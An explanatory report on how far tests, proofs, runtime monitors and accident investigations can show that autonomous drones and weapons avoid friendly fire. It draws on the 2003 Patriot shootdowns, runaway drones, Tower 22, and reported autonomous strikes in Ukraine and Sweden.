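Formal verification replaces trials with mathematical proof. Engineers describe a component precisely, state a property it must always have, and use a computer to show that no permitted input can violate that property. Suppose the decision to arm a warhead depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the crew has pulled the safety pin and whether the timer has run out. A computer can check all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. If the warhead stays unarmed in every combination where it should, the rule is correct for every possible flight.

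This works for simple components such as a timer, or the lock and the mode switch that mattered most in June. It doesn't work the same way for an object detector. There are 256^10,000 possible grey pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Mathematical shortcuts can sometimes prove, without checking every picture, that small changes to a given picture won't change its label. But nobody can define exactly what a friendly truck looks like in every picture, so a proof can't cover everything the detector has to get right.

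A proof can also miss the danger if it covers the wrong property. If engineers had proved that the GARC could never enter autonomy mode while its lock was on, the accident could still have happened, because the operator's message had released the lock. A more useful property would have been that no remote message can release the lock while a towline is attached. The boat would then need a sensor on its towing point, and the proof would depend on that sensor working. A proof of the software also assumes that the processor, the wiring and the person who installs the drone all behave as they do in the model.

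### What a runtime monitor can catch

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks the drone while it operates and takes over if the main software breaks a rule. The main software can be a large neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the monitor is simple enough to verify. The monitor might disarm the warhead when the timer runs out, or when the position estimates from two sensors differ by more than 100 metres. On the June boat, a monitor with a sensor on the towing point could have cut the engine as soon as it detected the engine running with the towline tight.

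A monitor reduces the number of trials an army needs, because testers can create faults deliberately and count how many the monitor catches. A monitor that misses more than 10 percent of faults has less than a 5 percent chance of catching 29 in a row, so 29 straight catches show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 90 percent. Showing that it catches at least 99 percent, with the same confidence, takes 299 straight catches.

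Suppose that the main software also completes 3,000 flights without a dangerous failure, which puts its failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the monitor catches nine out of ten of those failures, the drone as a whole fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights. The army has reached that figure with about 3,000 flights and 29 deliberate faults, instead of the 30,000 flights that the direct method needs. The combined figure is a little less certain because either of the two results could be wrong, but it holds with at least 90 percent confidence.

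The calculation assumes that the deliberate faults resemble the real ones. It is also invalid if the monitor misses the same cases that the main software gets wrong, as a second detector trained on the same pictures might.

The monitor also needs a safe fallback when it takes over. The boats in May stopped by themselves and became obstacles, so whether stopping was safe depended on what was around them. An armed drone presents the same problem as when it loses its link, because no way of coming down is safe everywhere.

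### Fielding a drone in stages

No test fully reproduces combat, so an army can treat early use as a further test and limit the damage a failure could do. It might start with unarmed flights over its own vehicles, move on to inert charges, then allow armed flights far from friendly troops with a short timer, and finally let the drones search closer to the front line. It can also release new software in stages, first to 50 drones and a few days later to the rest. Eight F-22 fighters lost their computers while crossing the International Date Line together. If one had crossed a day earlier, the others could have stayed where they were.

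The 3/*n* bound gives a rough guide to how fast an army can increase the number of flights. After *n* clean flights, another *n* under the same conditions would produce at most about three failures on average. Three may be tolerable when the drones are unarmed. To keep that average to at most about 0.3 for armed flights, the next stage would have to be no more than a tenth as large as all the flights so far. At that pace, it would take 25 stages to get from 3,000 clean flights to 30,000. Each new stage is also more dangerous than the last, so the earlier flights are weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

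Staged fielding works only if somebody has decided in advance which failure will stop the expansion, and if crews report failures that hurt nobody. If the June boat had moved only a metre and stopped, with the captain still at the wheel, the same mistaken message would have been just as important to investigate. Deadlines discourage that kind of patience. When the towboat capsized, Replicator had less than two months left to deliver thousands of drones, and by the deadline it had delivered only hundreds.

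## Investigations of friendly fire and runaway aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the three men aboard. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control trailer for the crew and several launchers. Its computer tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them with little human involvement. Although the Patriot is not a drone, its crews faced several of the problems that jamming causes for drones: poor communications, missing IFF replies and very little time to check the machine's classification. Investigators could also question the crews and examine wreckage and recordings, which they can seldom do after a drone strike.

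### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado strike aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

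The operators had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a separate report by US Central Command (CENTCOM), adds that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that they hit the Tornado at a range of 25 kilometres. They had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which may have strengthened their trust in the system.

The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq. Drone developers face a similar choice, because a broad target list covers more enemy vehicles but also more vehicles that only friendly forces use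 in that area.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's automation bias came partly from their training. The army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms.

### Why IFF did not save the Tornado

Coalition forces' IFF modes included Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement, and the inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack.

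Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault the crew did not know about. The most likely cause was a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning, but the inquiry did not confirm this. The air force had procedures for aircraft with a broken IFF, but the crew had no reason to follow them because they thought theirs was working.

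The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This gave the crew a narrower picture of the airspace, and the inquiry believed it might also have made the codes harder to obtain. The late shipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards, which would be a common-cause failure that did not involve jamming.

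The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either, so loading the codes would have made no difference.

The inquiry also listed "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, though the crew launched the missile themselves.

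The inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, the routes for returning aircraft and misleading instructions about flying without IFF. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the accident to holes lining up in slices of Swiss cheese, because several failures had to coincide. It presents the case as a lesson for Australian crews who were about to receive a similar system.

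After the inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure. A convoy near autonomous drones would need similar safeguards. A truck driver would have no more reason than the Tornado's crew to suspect that the beacon had failed, unless somebody queried it before the truck set off.

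### The Hornet and the Patriot radar

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports CENTCOM's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, CENTCOM's public summary does not explain why the batteries made this mistake.

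The two batteries that sent reports used the same type of radar and probably the same software, so their reports may share an error rather than confirm each other. A command centre that treats two such reports as independent will be far too confident in them. The same applies to two identical drones that both report an enemy tank.

Riggs (2004), a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. That could explain the Hornet's misclassification, but the finding was Riggs's, not CENTCOM's.

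The public summary also does not make clear how far the launch was a person's decision. According to the summary, as quoted by NBC News, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two interceptors followed. In Scharre's fuller account, in his 2018 book *Army of None*, the battery was in an automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to launch the missiles. If so, the Hornet incident is a closer parallel to the use of an autonomous weapon than the Tornado incident, because the human order that preceded the launch was not a deliberate decision to fire.

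In the third incident, in March, an American F-16 fired a HARM anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar that the pilot believed belonged to an enemy air defence system. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no one. Fox News reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, allied pilots tried to stay away from the Patriots. Fear of friendly missiles may have made this pilot quicker to fire, although this is not an official finding. Soldiers who distrust an autonomous drone might likewise shoot at it whenever it turns towards them.

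### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. The full report is classified, but in the public summary the board blames the Mode 4 IFF system, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and determination to fix it. It also found that American air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

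The board also criticized the Patriot's automation. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when a crew cannot examine every track. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

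When real targets are this rare, even a very accurate classifier will have a large share of false alarms. Suppose it detects all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It will raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so 31 percent of its alarms will be false. The board's summary mentions no Iraqi attack with an anti-radiation missile. If there was none, every alarm for that type of missile was false, including the one that led to the loss of the Tornado.

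The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. SpaceNews summarised the board as finding that the Patriots had too much autonomy. But the board also called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. Reducing the automation would therefore weaken that defence if a future enemy fired many missiles at once.

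Friendly fire could be more or less likely with a camera-guided drone than with a Patriot battery. The Patriot crew thought that waiting might kill them. A drone has no crew to protect, so its designers can make it circle and look again. But aircraft normally carry IFF and follow assigned routes, unlike most infantrymen and trucks. The Patriot also had a crew who could have declined to fire. The 2003 cases are strong evidence that a broad target category, a missing reply and poor communications can together lead to friendly fire, but they do not show how often a drone's object detector would make the same mistake.

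### The gun that killed nine soldiers

On 12 October 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured more than ten others during a live-fire exercise at the Lohatla training ground. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, swung sideways and fired along the line of guns next to it. This type of gun fires about 18 rounds a second, so the crews nearby had no time to react.

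Accounts of the cause differed. An army spokesman said the gun had jammed and then fired uncontrollably. He assumed a mechanical problem but also described the gun as computerised, and news reports soon called it a robot cannon. The defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman warned that if a computer error was to blame, the reason might never be known. The official inquiry, whose findings the defence minister presented in early 2008, concluded that a small pin had sheared, a mechanical failure that allowed the gun to swing outside its safe firing arc.

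The software explanation remained speculation, but the accident is still cited in writing about autonomous weapons as a case of a robot attacking its crew. This type of gun can aim under computer control, but if the inquiry was right, the soldiers were not targeted by software. The accident is more like a drone's charge exploding near the launch crew than a detector mistaking a friendly truck for an enemy one.

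The case's one lesson for drone designers is that the failure of a single part can defeat a safety limit. At Lohatla that limit was the gun's safe firing arc, which serves the same purpose as a drone's geofence. A separate, solid stop on the gun mount could have prevented the swing whether the fault lay in the pin or the software. The nearest equivalent on a drone is a timer that can cut power to the warhead without relying on the main computer.

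### Runaway aircraft

Armed forces have also lost control of aircraft that flew on without attacking anything. In the four cases below, official disclosure ranges from a clear technical explanation to nothing.

| Aircraft | What happened | Official account | Inferred or unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellcat target drone, California, August 1956 | It stopped obeying radio commands after take-off and flew over the Los Angeles area | Two US Air Force jets fired 208 rockets and missed; the drone ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert | Why radio control failed |
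| MQ-9 Reaper, Afghanistan, September 2009 | It stopped responding to its crew and headed for the border | The US Air Force said a crewed aircraft shot it down before it could leave Afghan airspace | Why it did not return by itself; the announcement gave no cause |
| MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter, Maryland, August 2010 | It flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered restricted airspace | The US Navy blamed a software fault; operators regained control after about half an hour | How far it would have flown without renewed contact |
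| S-70 combat drone, eastern Ukraine, October 2024 | A Russian fighter shot it down, and it fell in Ukrainian-held territory | Russia has published no explanation | That its operators had lost control, and that Russia wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands |

The Hellcat was a converted Second World War fighter that the Navy meant to use as a target. It carried no weapons, and the rockets fired to stop it did most of the damage. They fell around the town of Palmdale, where they hit property and started fires that burned about 1,000 acres, though nobody died. According to later accounts, the interceptors' automatic fire-control system failed to launch the rockets, and the crews had to aim by eye because the Air Force had removed the gunsights when it installed the system.

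The Fire Scout's lost-link software should have turned it round when contact ended, but the software fault prevented this. Such a fault can stay hidden for years because the software runs only when the link fails. Testers can expose it by deliberately cutting the link in a place where a runaway aircraft can do no harm.

The Reaper is a more worrying case because it was on a combat mission. According to later accounts, the fighter's missile destroyed the drone's engine, and the crew then regained contact and steered it into a mountain. Even so, there is no sign that the Reaper began an attack while it was out of control. Its crew selected its targets, so, unlike a fully autonomous drone, it could not start an attack while out of contact with the crew.

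The evidence on the S-70 comes from videos, wreckage and Ukrainian officials. The videos show a second aircraft close to the drone before the missile hit. The Russians had probably lost control of the drone, because they would otherwise have had little reason to shoot down a rare and expensive prototype. But neither the videos nor the wreckage shows whether the cause was jamming, a broken part or bad software. Reports that the wreckage included a glide bomb suggest that the drone was armed, but not that it had chosen a target by itself.

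In 1956, 2009 and 2024, air forces sent fighters after runaway drones. This can work against a single large aircraft with a long way to fly, but an army that launches hundreds of small quadcopters near its own trenches could not assign a fighter to each one.

The operators of the American aircraft could also tell that something was wrong because their commands had no effect. The crew of a fully autonomous drone without a radio expects no contact after launch, so they may not find out that it has strayed until it hits something.

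### The opposite error at Tower 22

Rules that prevent friendly fire can also let an enemy through. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. The next day, two US officials said the base's personnel had probably mistaken the drone for an American one returning from a surveillance flight, as Kingston (2024) reported for ABC News.

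The Army's final investigation did not confirm this. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, reports that the watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land at 5:30 a.m. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept its attention and its surveillance camera on the American drone, and the attack drone struck at 5:35. Investigators blamed the team's failure to assess the unknown object. The soldiers said they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

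On this account, the American drone was a distraction, and nobody mistook the enemy drone for a friendly one. The published findings do not support the original explanation, but it could still be partly true, because the Army withheld more than half of the report's 4,500 pages and redacted much of the rest.

Other failures added to the distraction. The night crew worked 12-hour shifts, the radars could not distinguish drones from other objects, and the enlisted leader in charge did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. Army Central, which oversees operations in the region, had turned down the base's requests for a better radar and a system to shoot down drones.

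The crew could order everyone to take cover without knowing whose drone it was. If failing to warn people of a real attack is as bad as 1,000 needless alarms, sounding the alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1 percent. Firing at the object would require much better evidence, because a mistake could destroy a friendly aircraft. An automated defence should have separate thresholds for warning and shooting, because with a single threshold it would either fire too readily or warn too late.

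The attackers may also have timed the strike for the landing, when the base had a poor view of other aircraft. If so, requiring automated defences to hold fire whenever a friendly drone is landing would give the enemy a similar opportunity every day.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran by early October. Friendly fire destroyed three of them, all F-15E fighters, over Kuwait on 2 March. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which might suggest a system like the Patriot, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who believe at least one Kuwaiti fighter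 was responsible.

On 4 December an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding that another US aircraft had targeted the jet by mistake. No published finding implicates an automated system in either incident, so they are not yet evidence about autonomous weapons, though the final investigations could change that.

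Later researchers may find such cases harder to count. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Losses of drones also receive less public explanation than losses of crewed jets. The Congressional Research Service's list of losses includes at least 45 MQ-9 Reapers, a figure from unnamed officials. The list does not say how each was lost, so it would not show whether American forces shot some down by mistake.

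### Why case reports give no rate

Case reports leave out the occasions on which nothing went wrong, so they cannot normally give a rate. The Patriot cases are unusual because the Defense Science Board published some of the missing numbers, but they support very different rates:

- Of the nine missiles and two aircraft in the board's account that Patriots engaged, two were friendly, or 18 percent.
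- Two aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,000.
- The board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, the rate is one in a million.

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A pilot would want the risk per sortie, while a commander deciding whether to trust an alarm would care more about the share of targets that turn out to be friendly. Neither figure applies to drones, which use different sensors and meet a different mix of friends and enemies.

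Even with the right denominator, two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If accidents happen independently, two in 41,000 sorties give a 95 percent confidence interval of about one accident per 170,000 sorties to one per 5,700. The real uncertainty is greater because both batteries belonged to the same army, ran similar software and had crews with similar training.

The available cases are also a biased sample. Armies investigate the death of a pilot thoroughly, but they may record a soldier killed by a stray drone as a casualty of enemy fire. Near misses rarely become public. If a Patriot crew saw a false missile symbol, waited 20 seconds and watched it change, there was no accident to investigate. Such cases would show how often people correct the machine, and without them human supervision looks less useful than it may be.

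Accident reports also cannot show whether automation makes friendly fire more or less common overall. People make such mistakes without automation, as when American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Abraham notes that a later official review found failures of command, communication, coordination and identification.

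## Reports of autonomous drones in combat

No army appears to have published an investigation of a combat attack by a fully autonomous drone. Public knowledge of such attacks comes mainly from drone makers, journalists and officials who have examined the enemy's wreckage. According to CSIS, Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy, and its military uses "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably, so a Ukrainian statement about autonomous drones may refer to piloted ones.

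| Event | Who says so | Physical evidence made public | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | One Ukrainian drone maker | None | Nobody could watch the flights |
| Russian V2U drones | Ukrainian technical analysts | Findings from intercepted drones | Observers inferred how the drones chose targets |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian officials and drone experts | Computers and wreckage from similar drones | The press did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people |
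| Swedish trial, January 2026 | The software's developer and press reports | The developer's own material | No independent test report |
| Altius drones in Ukraine, up to 2024 | Press reports | None | No list of crashes and their causes |
| Drones astray in NATO countries, 2025 and 2026 | Governments of the countries where they fell | Wreckage | Officials inferred why the drones strayed |

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

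The best-known claim that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers in Ukraine is based only on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He gave it at a press event in London, and New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public on 10 June.

Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets by itself. The crew had no video or link to the drones. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." A later inspection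 with piloted drones found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

Nobody has confirmed this officially. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, notes that the Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions and that other officials said humans make the final decision. Accounts also differ on Kokhanovskyy's role. Niles writes that the drones were his and that his company has not repeated the trial. But according to PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*, he said his present company had not taken part, though he knew about the project first-hand.

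Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject. He wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, according to Small Wars Journal. This does not make his story false, and the story does little to promote autonomous drones, since he described drones that could not tell one person from another and a test that his side did not repeat.

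The test may not have been the first of its kind either. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether any of them had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to select the target.

### Why the test could not show whether friendly troops were safe

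If everyone in the search area was Russian, a drone that recognised Ukrainian soldiers perfectly would have behaved the same way as one that attacked everybody, so the result would not show which kind was used. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the drones did not check which side people were on. In that case, Ukrainian soldiers were safe only if they were all outside the search area and every drone searched the right place.

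The crew could not check the second condition. The published figures imply an average speed of only 5 to 8 metres per second. It is unclear from the accounts whether a clock or a position estimate started the search mode. If a clock started it, and the autopilot had no satellite fixes to correct its speed, a headwind that slowed the drone by 2 metres per second would have left it 1.2 kilometres short after ten minutes. On a planned three-kilometre flight, it would have begun searching 1.8 kilometres from the launch point.

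The later inspection could not replace the missing video, because the piloted drones went to the target area and a drone that turned back or started searching too early would have done its damage elsewhere. If one drone hit each of the two soldiers and one hit the truck, that accounts for three of the ten drones. Several may have hit the truck, or one may have caused all the damage, but the public accounts do not say where the others went.

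Even the claim that autonomous drones killed the soldiers is an inference. Artillery or a piloted drone could have killed them, since Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar were among the most heavily contested places on the front. Pictures taken just before the launch would have strengthened the claim if they had shown the truck intact and the soldiers alive.

Even with better records, the sample would have been tiny. If all ten drones had passed close to Ukrainian vehicles and attacked none, the failure rate could still have been as high as 26 percent per flight, at 95 percent confidence.

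According to Tom's Hardware, one academic concluded from the story that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved works better militarily. Poor results would explain why nobody repeated the test, but so would Ukraine's own rules or the price of the equipment.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is much more evidence about the Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The dead were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and *NYT* (2026), an article by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, sets out the evidence.

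Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniya drones, a cheap Russian type, and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The lack of signals is further evidence that no pilot was flying them, although a drone can receive orders without transmitting.

Reporters saw only some of what the investigators described. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were its Jetson Orin modules, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). This confirmation identifies the hardware but not the software, for which the public has to rely on the Ukrainian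 experts who read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of target.

A Jetson Orin alone is weak evidence that a drone chooses its own targets, because the same computer can also match terrain pictures or follow a target that a human has chosen. The missing antennas and the code are more important evidence than the chip, which got most of the headlines. The Insider reports that in August Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. A Swedish drone described below also carried a small version.

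People had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where the software was apparently meant to pick out propane tanks. The usual label, "fully autonomous", is therefore open to dispute. A lawyer could argue that a human had selected a particular group of targets, the tanks at one named station, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the US directive. That argument would not apply to an order to hit any propane tank in the city.

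Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks. The software may therefore have selected the tanks correctly but killed three people through a flying error, which a tired human pilot with a poor video feed could also have made.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Some accounts go further than the evidence. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone "independently selected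 and struck a gas station". According to press accounts, people selected the station and the drone missed its target there. Anyone counting accidents from such databases would classify this one as a failure of target selection, although the known failure was in steering.

The case is therefore evidence about reliability and only indirectly about friendly fire. The victims were not Russian forces, and nothing suggests that the software misidentified them. On its way out, a drone that can't fly around buildings could also crash into one occupied by its own soldiers, but that would not show whether its detector could recognise them.

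Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. According to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing software that selects targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea. No deaths from the Ukrainian tests had been reported by late August. The reported tests are all in places the enemy holds. This is sensible because each army has few of its own troops there, but it also means that even hundreds of successful attacks would not show how the drones behave near friendly vehicles.

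### How to tell autonomy from outside

The Russian V2U is an older example of a drone without a radio link to a pilot. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in the V2Us they examined, but found a computer able to run recognition software. Observers have also seen these drones select targets on their own and coordinate in groups using visual markings.

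The missing parts are good evidence that nobody was steering. It is harder to tell from a drone's behaviour whether it chose its own target. A drone that dives on a truck may have been searching for any truck, or its crew may have loaded a picture of the road junction where the truck stood before launching it. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the stored mission or several flights in which the target had moved.

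The drones recognise each other's markings by camera, so jamming cannot stop the markings from working. An army could paint similar signs on its trucks to give the drones at least one way to recognise friendly vehicles without radio, although the enemy could copy the paint within days. The V2U reports mention nothing similar for protecting soldiers.

Many combat reports of "autonomous" attacks describe attacks that were only partly autonomous. In one strike recorded in the AI Incident Database, two Ukrainian soldiers looked at a building in Borysivka through the camera of a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. They checked the picture against a digital map and agreed on the target. The pilot locked on to it and flipped a switch, and the drone flew the rest of the way alone. The drone was a semi-autonomous weapon because the soldiers chose the target,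 even though no human steered the dive. If they had misread the map, the drone would have hit the wrong building.

Russia's Tyuvik light attack drones belonged to the same category in mid-2025. Their developers said that operators determined the targets first, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russian drone experts said that the autopilot relied on stored maps and image recognition.

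A Ukrainian night attack in 2025 is harder to classify. Firstpost, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that people gave three drones a target zone and that the drones worked out together when and how to strike. A human in effect selected the target if the zone contained a single known Russian position, but the drones selected it if the zone was a stretch of countryside. News reports seldom give the size of the zone, although it matters more to the safety of a friendly patrol nearby than whether the drones coordinated.

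### A strike on a Swedish test range

The Swedish trial took place in January 2026 but became widely known only in September. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising Amir's article, a small drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. The drone was an ALMA, from a project of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and used software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems.

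People set the limits of the mission and pressed the button to start it. Amir reported that the drone also relied on a map that a human had drawn. A pilot with a working link stood by throughout and did not intervene. In practice, this was a supervised weapon, and the trial did not include the situation that worries soldiers most, in which the drone makes a mistake and nobody can reach it.

BAE's press release described a three-day event for about 20 technology companies and did not mention the strike. The fullest technical account is *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software's developer, Scaleout. It describes a demonstration at Karlskoga, apparently the same event, but names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so it may concern another flight.

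Scaleout's article is partly advertising. It calls the conditions arctic, though Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. It first describes the drone as flying without GPS help but later lists GPS drift as a source of error, so the drone presumably had a satellite receiver. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a map boundary would hold under jamming. The company does admit that heavy fog challenged its object detector.

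The engineering details show one way in which a map could fail to protect friendly troops even with a perfect satellite position. The software estimates the distance to a vehicle from how large it looks. In a simple camera model,

*d* = *fW*/*w*,

where *W* is the vehicle's real width as seen from the drone, *w* is its width in the picture in pixels, and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The software has to take *W* from the label that the detector has assigned. Suppose that a friendly truck 7 metres long stands side-on, 300 metres away, and that the detector labels it a missile launcher 12 metres long. The software would then put it 514 metres away, 214 metres further forward than it is. If the permitted attack area begins 400 metres ahead, the map would place the truck inside it.

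Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 percent per picture. Averaging over many pictures reduced the error in the target's position to one or two metres. Averaging would not remove the error from a wrong label, which is proportionally the same in every picture. But the estimated position would move towards the drone as the drone approached, even though the truck was standing still, and a program could be designed to break off when it detects this.

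The drone also stores target positions. When a target vehicle disappears behind trees, the drone flies to the vehicle's last estimated position and searches for it again. This lets the attack continue when the detector briefly loses the target, but it also gives another vehicle time to take the target's place. If the enemy launcher drives away and a friendly recovery vehicle stops there, the drone could mistake the recovery vehicle for the launcher. The developer's account does not describe any check for friendly vehicles.

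### The Altius and drones that came down in allied countries

Unreliable drones can disappear from the record because armies stop flying them. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers of Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and missed their targets. There is no public list of the crashes, so it is impossible to say how many were due to jamming, broken parts or software.

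The withdrawal is evidence that the drones were unreliable, but not that they endangered Ukrainian troops, because a drone that falls into an empty field halfway to its target is fairly harmless. Anduril's chief executive has said that an operator approves each attack. If so, the failures are not evidence about autonomous target selection either.

Ukrainian long-range drones have come down in countries that support Ukraine. After one exploded in a field in southern Estonia in August 2025, Estonia's Internal Security Service said it was probably a Ukrainian drone meant for a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming and spoofing had probably pushed it off course. In late March 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russia's Baltic ports, Lithuania's prime minister said a drone that had crashed in Lithuania was Ukrainian. Another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Finland identified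 one that fell in its territory as Ukrainian, and Ukraine apologised and said Russian electronic warfare was the likely cause.

Spoofing is a plausible explanation, since Russia interferes heavily with satellite signals around the Baltic, but it is usually easier to identify a drone's model from the wreckage than to find out why it strayed. A faulty receiver or a mistyped waypoint could bring a drone down in the same field. Investigators would need the drone's navigation log to confirm spoofing. Ukraine has a reason to prefer the explanation that blames Russia, though the Estonian service had no obvious reason to invent it.

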